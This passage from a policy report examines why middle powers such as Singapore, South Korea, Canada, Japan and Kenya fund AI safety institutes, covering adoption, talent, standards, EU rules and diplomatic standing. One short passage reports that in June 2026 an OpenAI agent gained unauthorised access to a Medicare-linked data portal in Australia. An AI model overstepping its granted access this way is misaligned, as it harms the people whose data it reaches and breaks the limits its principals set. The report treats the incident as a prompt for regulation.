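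Singapore's agencies also try to get local tests recognised abroad. IMDA has matched its framework for generative AI to the one published by NIST, the American standards agency. The AI Verify Foundation expects this to make it easier for companies to meet their obligations in both countries. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* also links comparable tests to trust and adoption.

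AI adoption among larger firms in Singapore rose from 44 to 62.5 per cent in 2024, according to AAP's *Building AI-Ready Enterprises*, an official release. The accreditation scheme did not yet exist and the safety institute was new, so neither can have contributed much. AI Verify might have helped, but AI products also improved quickly that year, and companies in many countries were trying them. Although Singapore's record is good evidence that its government wants companies to adopt AI, it is weak support for the claim that testing leads them to do so.

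### South Korea's help for its own companies

South Korea has its own AI model builders to support, so its institute has a more direct industrial purpose. At the opening in November 2024, its head, Kim Myung-joo, described it as an organisation for "supporting local AI companies", not a regulator (The Korea Times, 2024). In The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*, he promised to remove obstacles for Korean companies going abroad and said he hoped Korea's AI law would be compatible with Europe's. The institute still lists helping domestic companies compete and enter the global market among the plans on its website.

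The institute's work since then is consistent with this. In *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (김, 2026), Kim said the institute had tested models from the government's sovereign AI programme and had taken part in evaluations for the internet company Kakao and the National Assembly before they deployed AI. He has asked the government for an isolated test facility that Korean companies could share. He also wants private firms to take over specialised evaluations, with the institute helping them reach a global standard, much as Singapore is doing.

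Kim's main commercial aim is for other countries to accept Korean test results. Suppose a company sells a model in Korea and three other countries, and a safety evaluation costs $300,000 in each. It would pay $1.2 million for four similar tests, but only $300,000 if the other three countries accepted the Korean one. The saving would matter most to smaller developers, since OpenAI or Google can easily pay for repeated tests. But the foreign authorities have to agree, and Kim described their acceptance only as a goal.

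A test can also help sell a product where no law requires one. At a round table reported by 정 (2026), in *한국, AI '모럴 리더십' 잡아야…안전·신뢰를 수출 경쟁력으로*, participants argued that Korea should treat safety and trust as a way for its companies to stand out abroad, and not only as a matter of compliance. Canadian officials similarly want to make trustworthiness a defining feature of Canadian models and export them to buyers looking for "trusted alternatives". Companies whose models are less capable than the best American ones have a reason to compete on something other than capability.

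Kim's institute serves the public as well as exporters. It plans to open a portal early in 2027 where people can report harm from AI, and in November it and the science ministry recruited 80 members of the public to look for errors and dangers. Kim argued that a state that has decided to turn the country into an AI society must give people somewhere to take their worries. This too is an argument about trust, though acting on it would also protect people who never use AI.

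### Keeping researchers and testers at home

Even if safety funding persuades nobody to use AI, it can benefit the economy by training researchers whom Canadian companies, hospitals and regulators can hire. Canadian officials have reason to worry about losing these researchers, because by their figures nearly 70 per cent of Canadian-led startups end up headquartered abroad. Canada's strategy lists evaluating the safety of advanced models among the skills the country needs to keep.

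Safety research may be an unusually good field for attracting talent. A university in Montreal can't offer the computing power of a frontier developer, but it can offer work alongside Yoshua Bengio, whose laboratory LawZero is based in the city. The institute's grants are a small part of Canada's effort to attract researchers. The government has a separate C$1.7 billion talent plan and intends to raise the number of AI research chairs it funds through CIFAR from 130 to nearly 200.

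South Korea's institute faces a more basic shortage of staff. It opened with eight people on loan from its parent research body, while its British counterpart had about 130 staff, some on salaries reported to reach 200 million won (about US$140,000). Kim wants private testing firms partly because a small institute can't employ specialists in everything from dangerous chemicals to teenage addiction.

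### Whether official approval changes what people choose

Nobody seems to have tested whether a safety institute's work makes people more willing to use AI. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where regulators have approved AI products for years.

*Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues, 2026) asked 3,000 American adults to imagine going to a clinic with a rash, which an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose one visit from each of six pairs and rated how much they would trust the diagnosis. The researchers varied the visits' features at random to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that somebody would choose a visit.

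| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 points |
| AI as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 points |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 points |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 points |
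| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 points |
| Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not approved | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the Mayo Clinic | Not certified | +11.1 points |
| Certified by the local hospital | Not certified | +7.8 points |

Government approval clearly helped. On average, people chose an approved system about 56 per cent of the time and an unapproved one about 44 per cent. But good performance and the presence of a clinician both mattered more. Approval from the Mayo Clinic, a famous private hospital group, helped exactly as much as approval from the federal regulator. This suggests that a good reputation can be enough, which is encouraging for institutes without legal powers but weakens the claim that the state has to do the testing. A new institute that most people have never heard of may not have the reputation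 of the Mayo Clinic or the regulator.

Both visits in every pair in the experiment used AI, so people could say which system they preferred but could not refuse AI altogether. The experiment therefore cannot rule out that approval moves customers from one product to another without adding any.

*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (Zhu, Stroud and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 340 American patients saw labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. In one experiment, the patients judged each label separately and rated their trust in the app and their intention to use it. Information about regulatory approval, accuracy, a doctor's oversight or the advantage over ordinary care multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by 1.47 to 1.73. If 50 per cent of patients would have been favourable without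 the information, this would raise the share to about 60 to 63 per cent. Details of how the maker protected data and managed safety problems had less influence. The patients were volunteers from a health research register, who may be readier than most people to believe official approval, and none of them had to use or pay for anything.

Surveys support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence, because people often misjudge what would change their behaviour. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) cites a Portuguese survey that found transparency and strong regulation to be the most important elements of trust in AI used by public bodies. An institute without powers can provide some transparency but not regulation.

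Canada's argument is therefore weakest on how people would learn about the institute's work. If the institute's approval had the same 11-point effect as the FDA's, and one business in ten knew about it, AI use would rise by about 1 percentage point, while the strategy calls for 48. Even that estimate is generous, because the institutes don't generally approve products, and in the joint exercises they did not name the chatbots they tested. Singapore's accredited testers and Canada's planned certificates are closer to what the experiments measured.

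An institute could still protect public trust without anyone noticing, by finding a fault before it causes a scandal. This is probably the better form of the argument, but it is almost impossible to check because nobody can count the scandals that did not happen. Whether the argument is right may not matter much for explaining why governments pay, since ministers can fund an institute in the mistaken belief that it will raise adoption.

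### Whether an institute that promotes AI can criticise it

An institute that is supposed to raise adoption has a reason to be lenient with the products it tests. Its staff know that a bad result may put customers off and will displease ministers who promised growth. Without lying, they can choose easier tests, delay a report or describe a serious weakness as an area for improvement.

Warning people about an AI product's flaws seems to reduce their trust in it slightly. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people had access to a sycophantic chatbot, one that agrees with its users too readily, with either no label or one of three warnings. The two warnings that disclosed the sycophancy or its effects lowered trust and made people slightly less likely to say they would return, by 0.11 to 0.15 standard deviations.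 However, they had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice swayed people. This is an unwelcome result for a government that wants both adoption and safety, since the warnings made the product less appealing and did little to protect its users.

South Korea's institute is the most exposed to this pressure. It tests models that the government has paid companies to build, and it aims to help those companies sell abroad. Kim has said that a domestic evaluation must not put another burden on firms. He was referring to repeated testing, but a company could easily use the same words to object to a result it dislikes.

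In September 2026 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, called for aviation-style safeguards for AI, as reported in CNA's *AI needs aviation-style safeguards to build trust as adoption grows* (2026). Aviation also offers a warning about making one agency both promote an industry and regulate its safety. The US Federal Aviation Administration had both duties until 1996, when Congress removed its duty to promote air travel after a ValuJet crash killed 110 people and critics blamed the double role for lax supervision.

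The usual reply is that softening findings defeats its own purpose, because people stop believing an evaluator that has misled them. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels for AI-generated images, provides some evidence for this. It found that users' trust in labels was fragile once some of them proved wrong. An institute that expects to publish hundreds of results has much to lose from one false reassurance. The reply is especially strong where the aim is to support exports. If Korea's tests became known as easy to pass, foreign authorities would have no reason to accept them, and Korean companies would again have to pay for four tests.

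The people who gain from a lenient finding may not be the ones who suffer the damage later. Suppose a flattering report brings 10 units of good publicity now, but each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the fault it hides will come out and do 100 units of damage. Over ten years, the chance of exposure is about 40 per cent and the expected loss is about 40 units, so the institute should be honest. A minister who will leave office in two years faces about a 10 per cent chance of exposure and an expected loss of about 10 units, and might as well take the publicity.

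Much therefore depends on whether ministers can influence or hold back what an institute publishes. Kim's institute leaves decisions about releasing a product to companies and the government, so its testers at least don't have to weigh the commercial cost of stopping one. Private testers have a different problem, because the companies they test are their customers. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study of AI labels, found mixed opinions on self-certification, and one interviewee wanted a central body so that companies could not invent their own labels. Singapore's foundation can refuse to renew a lenient testing firm's accreditation after a year, though it also wants the testing industry to grow. Canada has promised "transparent" evaluations, but its institute has apparently still not published its report on OpenAI. Publishing a bad result for a model from Cohere, which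 the government hopes to turn into a national champion, would be a harder test of that promise.

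## Influence over international rules

A Korean company can rely on a Korean test to sell a model abroad only if foreign authorities accept the test's method. A government that helps write that method can try to make it suit its own companies, languages and laws.

A country has influence over international rules when a rule, a standard or a developer's conduct changes in a way that it would not have without that country. If Singapore's delegates raised the chance of an international standard requiring tests in several languages from 50 to 70 per cent, their influence would be 20 percentage points. If the chance had already been 95 per cent, they could have added at most 5 points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without them, so the best available evidence is usually indirect, such as a passage that one country drafted and another country's regulator later adopted.

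Governments can look for influence by four routes:

- technical standards, which delegates negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), and which companies may ignore until a law or contract refers to them;
- shared test methods, which institutes agree among themselves;
- market access conditions, which a developer must meet to sell in the country;
- research priorities, which suggest what scientists and funders should work on first but oblige nobody.

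### The argument for bringing technical work

The argument for using an institute to gain influence assumes that large governments and companies will write rules for advanced AI whether or not small states take part, and that those who bring technical work to the negotiations shape the result. On this argument, a small state that wants the rules to suit it should pay for an institute, because an institute employs people who can do that work.

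*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) argues that institutes are well placed to contribute because they have technical staff, government standing, foreign contacts and the ability to bring together a country's companies and scientists. Every national delegation has an equal vote in the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. The two organisations act on members' proposals rather than setting their own agenda, so a Singaporean draft can start a project just as an American one can. Standards are mostly voluntary, but lawmakers can make one binding by citing it in legislation.

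An equal vote in ISO gives a country less influence than it suggests, because industry leads most of the drafting and decisions depend on consensus. The committees are also slow, typically revising a standard every five years. Fort therefore suggests that smaller groups of institutes work alongside ISO. For example, the eleven signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration could quickly agree on safety thresholds, but would have little legitimacy elsewhere. A worldwide group would have more legitimacy, but would be slower and have less expertise. Kenya is not among the eleven, so it would have a say mainly in the slower, worldwide group.

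Fort describes what institutes could do and finds that by August 2024 they had done fairly little of it. The EU has since provided some evidence for the second premise and against the third. Its AI Office wanted better methods for judging loss-of-control risk, the danger that people will be unable to correct or shut down an AI system. According to Schwab and colleagues, it hired METR, an American non-profit evaluator, for technical help. Technical work gave METR a way into European regulation, but METR is not a government institute, and a country could get similar work from a private group or a university.

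Technical standards for the EU's AI Act offer another possible route to influence. A company is legally presumed to comply with the Act if it follows a "harmonised standard", which European standards bodies write and the EU formally publishes. Schwab and colleagues found that no such standard yet exists for general-purpose models. The European bodies cooperate closely with ISO, so a Canadian or Japanese expert could in principle write a test method for ISO that later gains legal force in 27 countries. Such influence would be easy to trace, but there is no example of it yet.

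### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025, Singapore's government brought together more than 100 AI researchers and officials from eleven countries, including staff of leading American developers and scientists from Chinese universities. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, published in May as a result of the meeting, sorts research problems into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It also identifies research that rivals would benefit from sharing, such as better ways of measuring risk, since an accident with one company's model could damage them all.

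Singapore clearly influenced the list of research problems in the Consensus, because its government convened the meeting. It is also one of few governments whose invitation both American and Chinese scientists could comfortably accept. But the list matters only if it changes what research people do, which is much harder to show. Many of the participants were already working on these problems, and they built on an earlier international report on AI safety. Nobody is required to fund anything on the list. Stronger evidence of influence would be a funder that moved money to a neglected problem and cited the Consensus as its reason.

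Singapore's work on shared test methods had a clearer influence, because other countries' reviewers followed its guide in the Network's joint chatbot tests. Another lead country would probably have made some different choices. But the chatbots were unnamed, so no developer had to respond to the results, and Singapore mostly influenced other institutes.

Singapore has also gone further than most governments in suggesting what developers should check. Schwab and colleagues found only six provisions that call for assessing, before a model's release, whether it could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Five are in EU documents and the sixth is in Singapore's AI Verify framework, which is voluntary, so developers can sell in Singapore without following it.

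### Japan and the Hiroshima Process

Japan's main success in shaping international rules came before it had an institute. As president of the G7 group of large democracies in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which the group's leaders launched at their May summit. In October they agreed on eleven guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Under the code, developers should test for risks before and after release, report serious incidents, protect their models from theft and publish what the models can and can't do.

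Schwab and colleagues call it the first multilateral agreement to define its scope by capability, because it covers "the most advanced AI systems" whatever people use them for. Japan then recruited other governments into a Friends Group, which includes sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions in the Schwab study. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting scheme in which companies describe how they follow the code. About twenty organisations filed reports that spring, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The reports are a small change in developers' conduct, and they would probably not exist if Japan had focused its presidency on something else.

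The code's content is harder to credit to Japan. In July 2023, seven American companies had promised the White House to have their models tested before release, share information about risks and invest in security, so developers could sign up to much of the code without changing their plans. Japan contributed a forum and several years of persistent diplomacy, and probably helped make a voluntary approach respectable while the EU was completing a binding law.

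Japan set up its safety institute in February 2024, four months after the G7 agreed the code, so the institute can't have shaped it. The institute may have helped with the reporting scheme and later guidance, but Japan was able to influence the code because it belonged to the G7 and held its presidency. Singapore, South Korea and Kenya are not members, so they lack that opportunity. The Hiroshima Process suggests that well-placed diplomats can write general principles without an institute, but they would need technical help to specify how a developer should test for each risk.

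### South Korea's AI Framework Act

South Korea has set conditions on market access, the route that binds developers most directly. Its AI Framework Act, also translated as the AI Basic Act, came into force on 22 January 2026. The Act aims to protect human rights and dignity, improve the quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness, according to CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025).

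The main safety duty, in Article 32, requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life. They must also report the results to the science ministry, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The US International Trade Administration lists the criteria for these systems as training with more than 10^26 computing operations, state-of-the-art technology and a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights. The reporting requirement is unusual. Fewer than a quarter of the risk assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to give the results to an authority. But the Act does not require developers to look for any specific catastrophic danger, such as help with biological weapons.

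Under Article 30, a company offering "high-impact" AI should make an effort to have it verified or certified beforehand. High-impact AI means a system that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or rights in areas such as health care, hiring or energy supply. Schwab and colleagues count this provision as a binding duty to evaluate, but it is much weaker than that description suggests. The duty depends on what people use a system for, and a company that tries and fails to get a certificate has arguably complied. This may be why Schwab and colleagues are inconsistent about the provision.

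On paper, the Act covers foreign companies whose systems may affect users in Korea, according to *South Korea's AI Basic Act* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A foreign provider without a Korean office must appoint a local representative if it has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$680 million), Korean sales of at least 10 billion won, or a million daily users in the country. The Daily Star's *South Korea rolls out new law to regulate AI* lists OpenAI and Google among the companies that meet these thresholds.

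The Act has had much less effect in practice. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the Act came into force, the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria for the safety duty. That is surprising, because the research group Epoch AI had estimated that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. Officials may have distrusted such estimates or thought the models failed one of the other criteria. They also promised a grace period of at least a year without investigations or penalties. After that, a company can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct a problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about US$20,000).

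A company with revenue of 1 trillion won would hardly notice Korea's maximum fine, which is 0.003 per cent of that revenue. The EU's fines start at about 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, or 10 billion won for the same company, more than 300 times the Korean maximum. A developer might still obey the Act to protect its reputation or its government contracts, and Korean officials gain a local contact to call in an emergency. But companies also need to know what to obey, and in November 2026 김 reported criticism that the Act does not make clear who has which duty.

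Korea's institute also seems unlikely to have been a source of the rules. It opened in November 2024, and the National Assembly passed the Act a month later, after years of debate over earlier bills, so the institute had little time to contribute. The Act gave the institute a legal basis. The threshold of 10^26 operations had appeared in an American executive order in 2023 and in California's law in 2025 before Korean officials put it in their decree, so American rules seem to have influenced Korea on this point.

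### The Brussels effect

If any jurisdiction without a frontier developer can change how American companies build AI, it's probably the EU. The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way EU rules spread beyond Europe. Companies may follow EU rules everywhere because running separate versions of a product costs more, and other governments may copy the rules.

A small country can get a developer to provide paperwork or a local contact, but not to make an expensive change to its model unless bigger markets require the same. Suppose a developer earns $5 billion a year in the EU, and an EU rule would cost $200 million to follow worldwide. A separate model for Europe would cost $300 million, so the developer follows the rule everywhere. If the rule only required extra documents for European customers, at a cost of $20 million, the developer would write the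 documents and change nothing elsewhere. If Singapore adopted the $200 million rule and the developer earned $30 million a year there, it would stop selling in Singapore.

Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that most AI rules are cheap to follow in one market alone. To comply with the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data, and then had little reason to maintain weaker ones for other countries. In contrast, the main expense in AI is building the model, and a company can then sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full risk assessments and disclosures.

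The EU's Code of Practice provides the counter-argument. It sets out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety measures apply to models rather than to particular products, so a developer can't limit testing for loss of control, or protection of the weights from theft, to Europe. Making a separate model for each market would be so expensive that the Code becomes the worldwide baseline for every company that signs it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also accepts that access to the European market has changed how large American technology companies behave.

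The counter-argument is right about the costs, but it applies only to companies that sign the Code. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Several signatories had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so it is unclear how much signing changed their practices. The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026 (이 and 남, 2026, *EU AI법 집행 본격화*).

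Other governments have copied the EU selectively. Several have adopted its category of high-risk uses, but of the countries Schwab and colleagues studied, only Korea has followed it in regulating general-purpose models as a class. Chile's government drafted a bill closely modelled on the AI Act, but companies, academics and civil society groups opposed it at public hearings. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

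The Brussels effect is a poor reason for Canada or Japan to fund an institute. If the EU makes models safer everywhere, Canadians benefit even though Canada had no influence on the rules, and their government has one more reason to free-ride. France and Germany, however, help make EU law, so their institutes' work could reach developers through it.

### Leicht's case against steering from outside

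Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that countries without frontier developers should give up trying to influence how Americans build AI. Leicht is addressing AI safety advocates, but the argument applies equally to any government that funds an institute in the hope of influence.

Leicht first argues that trying to steer AI development from outside doesn't work. The EU's AI Act is unpopular, its enforcement has been repeatedly delayed by the EU, and its drafters relied on assumptions about AI from 2023. Leicht admires the safety chapter of the Code of Practice but expects any developer that finds part of it truly burdensome to ask the US government for help. The chapter may also add little to what California already requires. International agreements are weaker still, because the United Nations can't compel a great power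 that objects. Leicht thinks most people who matter haven't noticed a call at the UN for "red lines", things AI should never be allowed to do.

Leicht also thinks "the heyday of governing the US from outside its borders is over." Regulating foreign companies through market access works best when officials can settle the details quietly, before politicians take an interest, which helped the EU with data protection. AI is now a major political issue, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules that affect American companies.

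The second part of the argument is that seeking such influence does harm. American opponents of regulation can dismiss safety measures as European imports, which hinders people who want similar laws in the United States. Advocates who openly describe foreign laws as a way to pressure American companies provoke resistance even to modest treaties. They also ask their own government to use scarce bargaining power for the benefit of the whole world, and so lose credibility with ministers whose job is to look after their own country.

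Money, talent and political goodwill are limited, so Leicht would use them to prepare for AI that other countries will build anyway. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to build defences. A country whose workers lose income to American AI companies can't tax those companies as the US government can. Sudden shifts in military power could start wars. Leicht wants safety experts to help governments with these problems, partly by speeding up defensive technologies. Governments strengthened this way might eventually gain some influence over AI development too.

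Events in 2026 have mostly supported Leicht's view of American politics. In June the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's newest models without consulting its allies. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes an American visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, as punishment for not going along with American interests. Canadian or Japanese ministers can reasonably fear similar treatment if they enforce a costly rule.

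The evidence that foreign rules harm safety work inside the United States is weaker. Leicht offers political judgement but no measurements, and American politicians had their own reasons to oppose regulation. California and New York passed laws on frontier AI even though foreign rules had supposedly discredited such regulation. But those laws also make it harder to gain influence from abroad, because a foreign rule that matches American law is easy to enforce but changes little, while one that demands much more would have a real effect but invites retaliation.

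An institute can avoid much of Leicht's criticism by informing decisions at home instead of trying to influence others. Leicht seems to value teams that do this, and elsewhere cites the British taskforce that became the first AI safety institute as a model for government experts.

### Whether common practice hardens into rules

The most hopeful reply to Leicht is that binding rules grow out of established practice. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect "convergence through practice". Developers make voluntary promises, evaluators develop common ways to check them, and customers and insurers start to expect the checks. Eventually a company that refuses the checks is at a disadvantage, or a legislature writes them into law. Under this theory, a small institute should work on methods now, while few people care, because lawmakers will later use whatever methods exist.

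Safety frameworks began at an American company and became binding mainly through American states. Anthropic published one in 2023, setting out what it would do as its models became more dangerous. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own. California now requires large developers to publish them, and New York will from January 2027. By co-hosting the summit, South Korea's government may have sped up this process without changing the outcome.

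A more pessimistic Chatham House study, cited by Schwab and colleagues, concludes that governments will coordinate seriously only after an AI crisis that crosses borders, and only where they can build on existing institutions. Australia has since had a small crisis of that kind. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. OpenAI told the government in September, and ministers commissioned a rapid review.

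On 10 November Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that frontier developers operating in the country would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that developers would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks.

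Australia's plan is evidence against Leicht's prediction that governments outside the United States will avoid regulating American developers, although parliament has not yet passed it and the US government has not yet challenged it. The breach prompted the plan, and nothing suggests that Australia's year-old institute did. The institute could still affect what "independent evaluation" means in practice, including which tests to run, who may run them and what counts as failing. If the regulator adopts the methods that the Network agreed in Seoul in July, the countries that drafted them will have a traceable effect on what American companies must do.

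The institutes' technical work is a plausible way to influence international rules, but only a fairly narrow part of them. Practices shared among institutes are more likely to determine how developers test their models than what they may build. Legislatures that want to require tests usually have to borrow a method, because few politicians can write one. Limits on development would cost companies far more than tests, and shared practices would not remove companies' reason to resist those limits.

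### Other uses for the money

Critics of trying to influence international rules have proposed other ways for these countries to spend money on AI. The cheapest is to use foreign AI well and defend against its misuse. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, argue that countries without frontier developers can compete, and even lead, in adapting the best models to their governments and economies. Defensive work, such as repairing software in hospitals and power stations, protects residents whether or not any developer changes its behaviour. The Bennett School recommends public procurement that supports domestic companies, stricter competition policy and help for open-source models.

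Others would buy or bargain for guaranteed access to the best models. In an interview with Reed (2026), Leicht favours having allies supply data centres, manufacturing and parts for the AI supply chain while American companies build the models. A government could offer computing capacity in exchange for access. Europe, Japan and South Korea also make machines, materials and memory chips that the American industry needs. In *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that countries pool such assets and negotiate for access together. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that they should turn to China if the United States refuses.

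After the June order to Anthropic, a contract with a developer no longer looks like a guarantee. The promise would have to come from the US government and remain binding even if the government changed its mind. Threatening to withhold chips or machines is also dangerous for countries that depend on American military protection.

If countries without frontier developers can trust neither the companies nor Washington, their remaining option is to build a frontier model themselves. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that mid-sized economies could build one together because their combined computing power would probably be enough within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep up. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates the cost at about $500 billion over four years.

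| Cost of a joint frontier model | Leicht's estimate |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips and the data centres for them | $275–300 billion |
| Subsidies and payments to keep voters, industries and host regions on side | $80 billion |
| Staff, including compensation for shares they give up at American companies | $65 billion |
| Parts of existing companies such as Mistral and Cohere | $25 billion |
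| Computing power to use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Energy and electricity grids | $13 billion |
| Access to foreign coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

These are rough guesses, as Leicht admits, and not all of them add up. The staff budget includes $10 billion for 150 senior researchers at $5–8 million a year each, but four years of their pay would come to only $4.8 billion even at the top rate. The difference is about 1 per cent of the total. The cost of chips matters much more, and Leicht told Reed that each six months of delay would probably add $100 billion.

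Politics could stop the project even if the money were available, and Leicht predicts that it won't happen. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia might join, but that Britain, Japan and South Korea probably couldn't be relied on to do so, because they depend on the US for their security. The US could also block exports of the chips, which come from Nvidia, an American company. Brookings describes a draft letter from the US State Department warning that governments in its AI supply-chain alliance can't also belong to conflicting "duplicative initiatives". The warning was apparently aimed at a Chinese organisation, but its wording could cover a joint project among allies.

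Some writers propose less ambitious plans. Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* proposes a shared open model one or two steps behind the best, to preserve competition and give countries a choice of supplier. Leicht replies that such a model is too weak if the United States withholds its best systems, and a poor investment if it doesn't. This objection seems too strict, since a slightly worse model could still keep a tax office running during a dispute with Washington. Brookings would concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals and power grids, where Europe, Japan and South Korea have useful data and expertise, with governments as the first customers. Even this plan would cost several hundred billion dollars. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends choosing among four strategies: specialising in one part of the supply chain,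 aligning with a superpower, sharing capacity with other countries, or using AI from several sources.

South Korea funds both a safety institute and its own models. In August 2026 its new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that American export controls could return at any time and promised to keep building domestic capability (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). He also wanted to review whether the government's model-building programme could narrow the gap with the frontier.

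For most of these governments, the institute's budget is far too small to pay for building models instead. If the EU, Canada and Australia split Leicht's $500 billion project by population, Canada's share would be about C$335 per resident each year, roughly 1,400 times the original annual cost of its institute. The institute's first C$50 million could pay for a useful amount of defensive work, or for specialists to negotiate access to models, but both would need some of the same expertise as an institute.

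## Diplomatic standing, alliances and imitation

Having an AI safety institute may change how other governments treat a country, even if the institute doesn't change any rules or AI models. Standing here means this change in treatment. For example, if US officials invite Kenya to a founding meeting but not Nigeria, Kenya has standing on AI safety that Nigeria lacks. Other signs of standing are offers of partnership, seats on advisory bodies and early warnings from allies.

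Unlike a public good, diplomatic standing goes only to governments that send people to the meetings, so it can work as a selective incentive against free-riding. Standing is also relative. Only a handful of countries had an AI safety institute in May 2024, and each new one makes the others less distinctive. Eventually an institute does little for a minister's standing beyond avoiding the embarrassment of not having one.

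### A niche for middle powers

Scholars of international relations have long studied how countries below the rank of great power get noticed, but they do not agree on which countries count as middle powers. Schwab and colleagues describe definitions based on economic and military strength, regional influence, conduct in international organisations and what a country's diplomats call it. Because of that last criterion, a government can gain middle-power status partly by claiming it.

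Gareth Evans, Australia's foreign minister from 1988 to 1996, popularised the term "niche diplomacy" for concentrating on a few subjects where a country can achieve something worthwhile. Norway became known for mediating peace talks. Canada led the campaign for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. In Ottawa, 122 governments signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

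Applied to AI safety, the argument is that governments pay attention to countries with something to offer on a pressing subject. In 2023 few governments had expertise in advanced AI, so a small team could stand out, and an institute was a cheap and visible way to set one up. That attention should bring things citizens value, such as investment, early warnings or help in a crisis.

The hardest part to establish is whether citizens ever receive those benefits. A country that hosts a good AI summit may still face the same tariffs and export controls. Some of the reward also goes to ministers and envoys, who enjoy attending the taxpayer-funded meetings.

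### Who represents Kenya

Kenya helped found the Network while spending little or nothing on an institute, so a wish to test models can hardly explain its membership. The Network's members are mostly technical bodies, but Kenya joined through a diplomatic one. Philip Thigo, President William Ruto's special envoy on technology, represented Kenya at the launch in San Francisco, according to Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. Thigo's office belongs to the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs, according to Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance*.

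Kenya's institute was still only a plan four months after the launch, when the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) listed "a national AI risk and safety institute" among the projects to develop. A draft policy proposed it again in July 2026, and the information ministry opened the draft for two weeks of comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*. The Star (2026) reports that the proposed Kenya AI Safety Institute would check high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely deployed. According to Techpoint Africa, its duties would also include red-teaming and incident tracking.

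Adan and colleagues say Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team. However, the Kenyan government's documents make it very unlikely that a separate institute existed in mid-2026, and Schwab and colleagues did not find an evaluation body there. Adan and colleagues may have meant the officials who take part in the Network's joint tests.

Kenyan officials have been fairly open about wanting diplomatic standing. At the launch, Thigo spoke of making the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", and *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*, from the state broadcaster KBC, described the members as "a prestigious group of nations". By September 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026), the government was presenting its AI safety work, which focuses on children, as part of an effort to put Kenya at the centre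 of global conversations about AI.

### Kenya's plans at home

The indicators in Kenya's strategy are more informative than the speeches. Besides the institute, officials planned an AI diplomacy programme, which they would judge partly by the number of "value-adding partnerships" with foreign bodies. They would judge the institute, together with two projects on standards, by the number of policies and regulations adopted. If the government had mainly wanted to test models, it would probably have counted tests.

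The emphasis on diplomacy may reflect Kenya's budget as much as its preferences, since an envoy costs less than technical testing and can start work immediately. Canada's original funding of C$10 million a year is about 0.0003 per cent of its GDP. The same share of Kenya's GDP, which is roughly US$130 billion, would be about US$400,000 a year. That might pay for a few specialists, but not for the secure computers and repeated tests needed to evaluate a frontier model.

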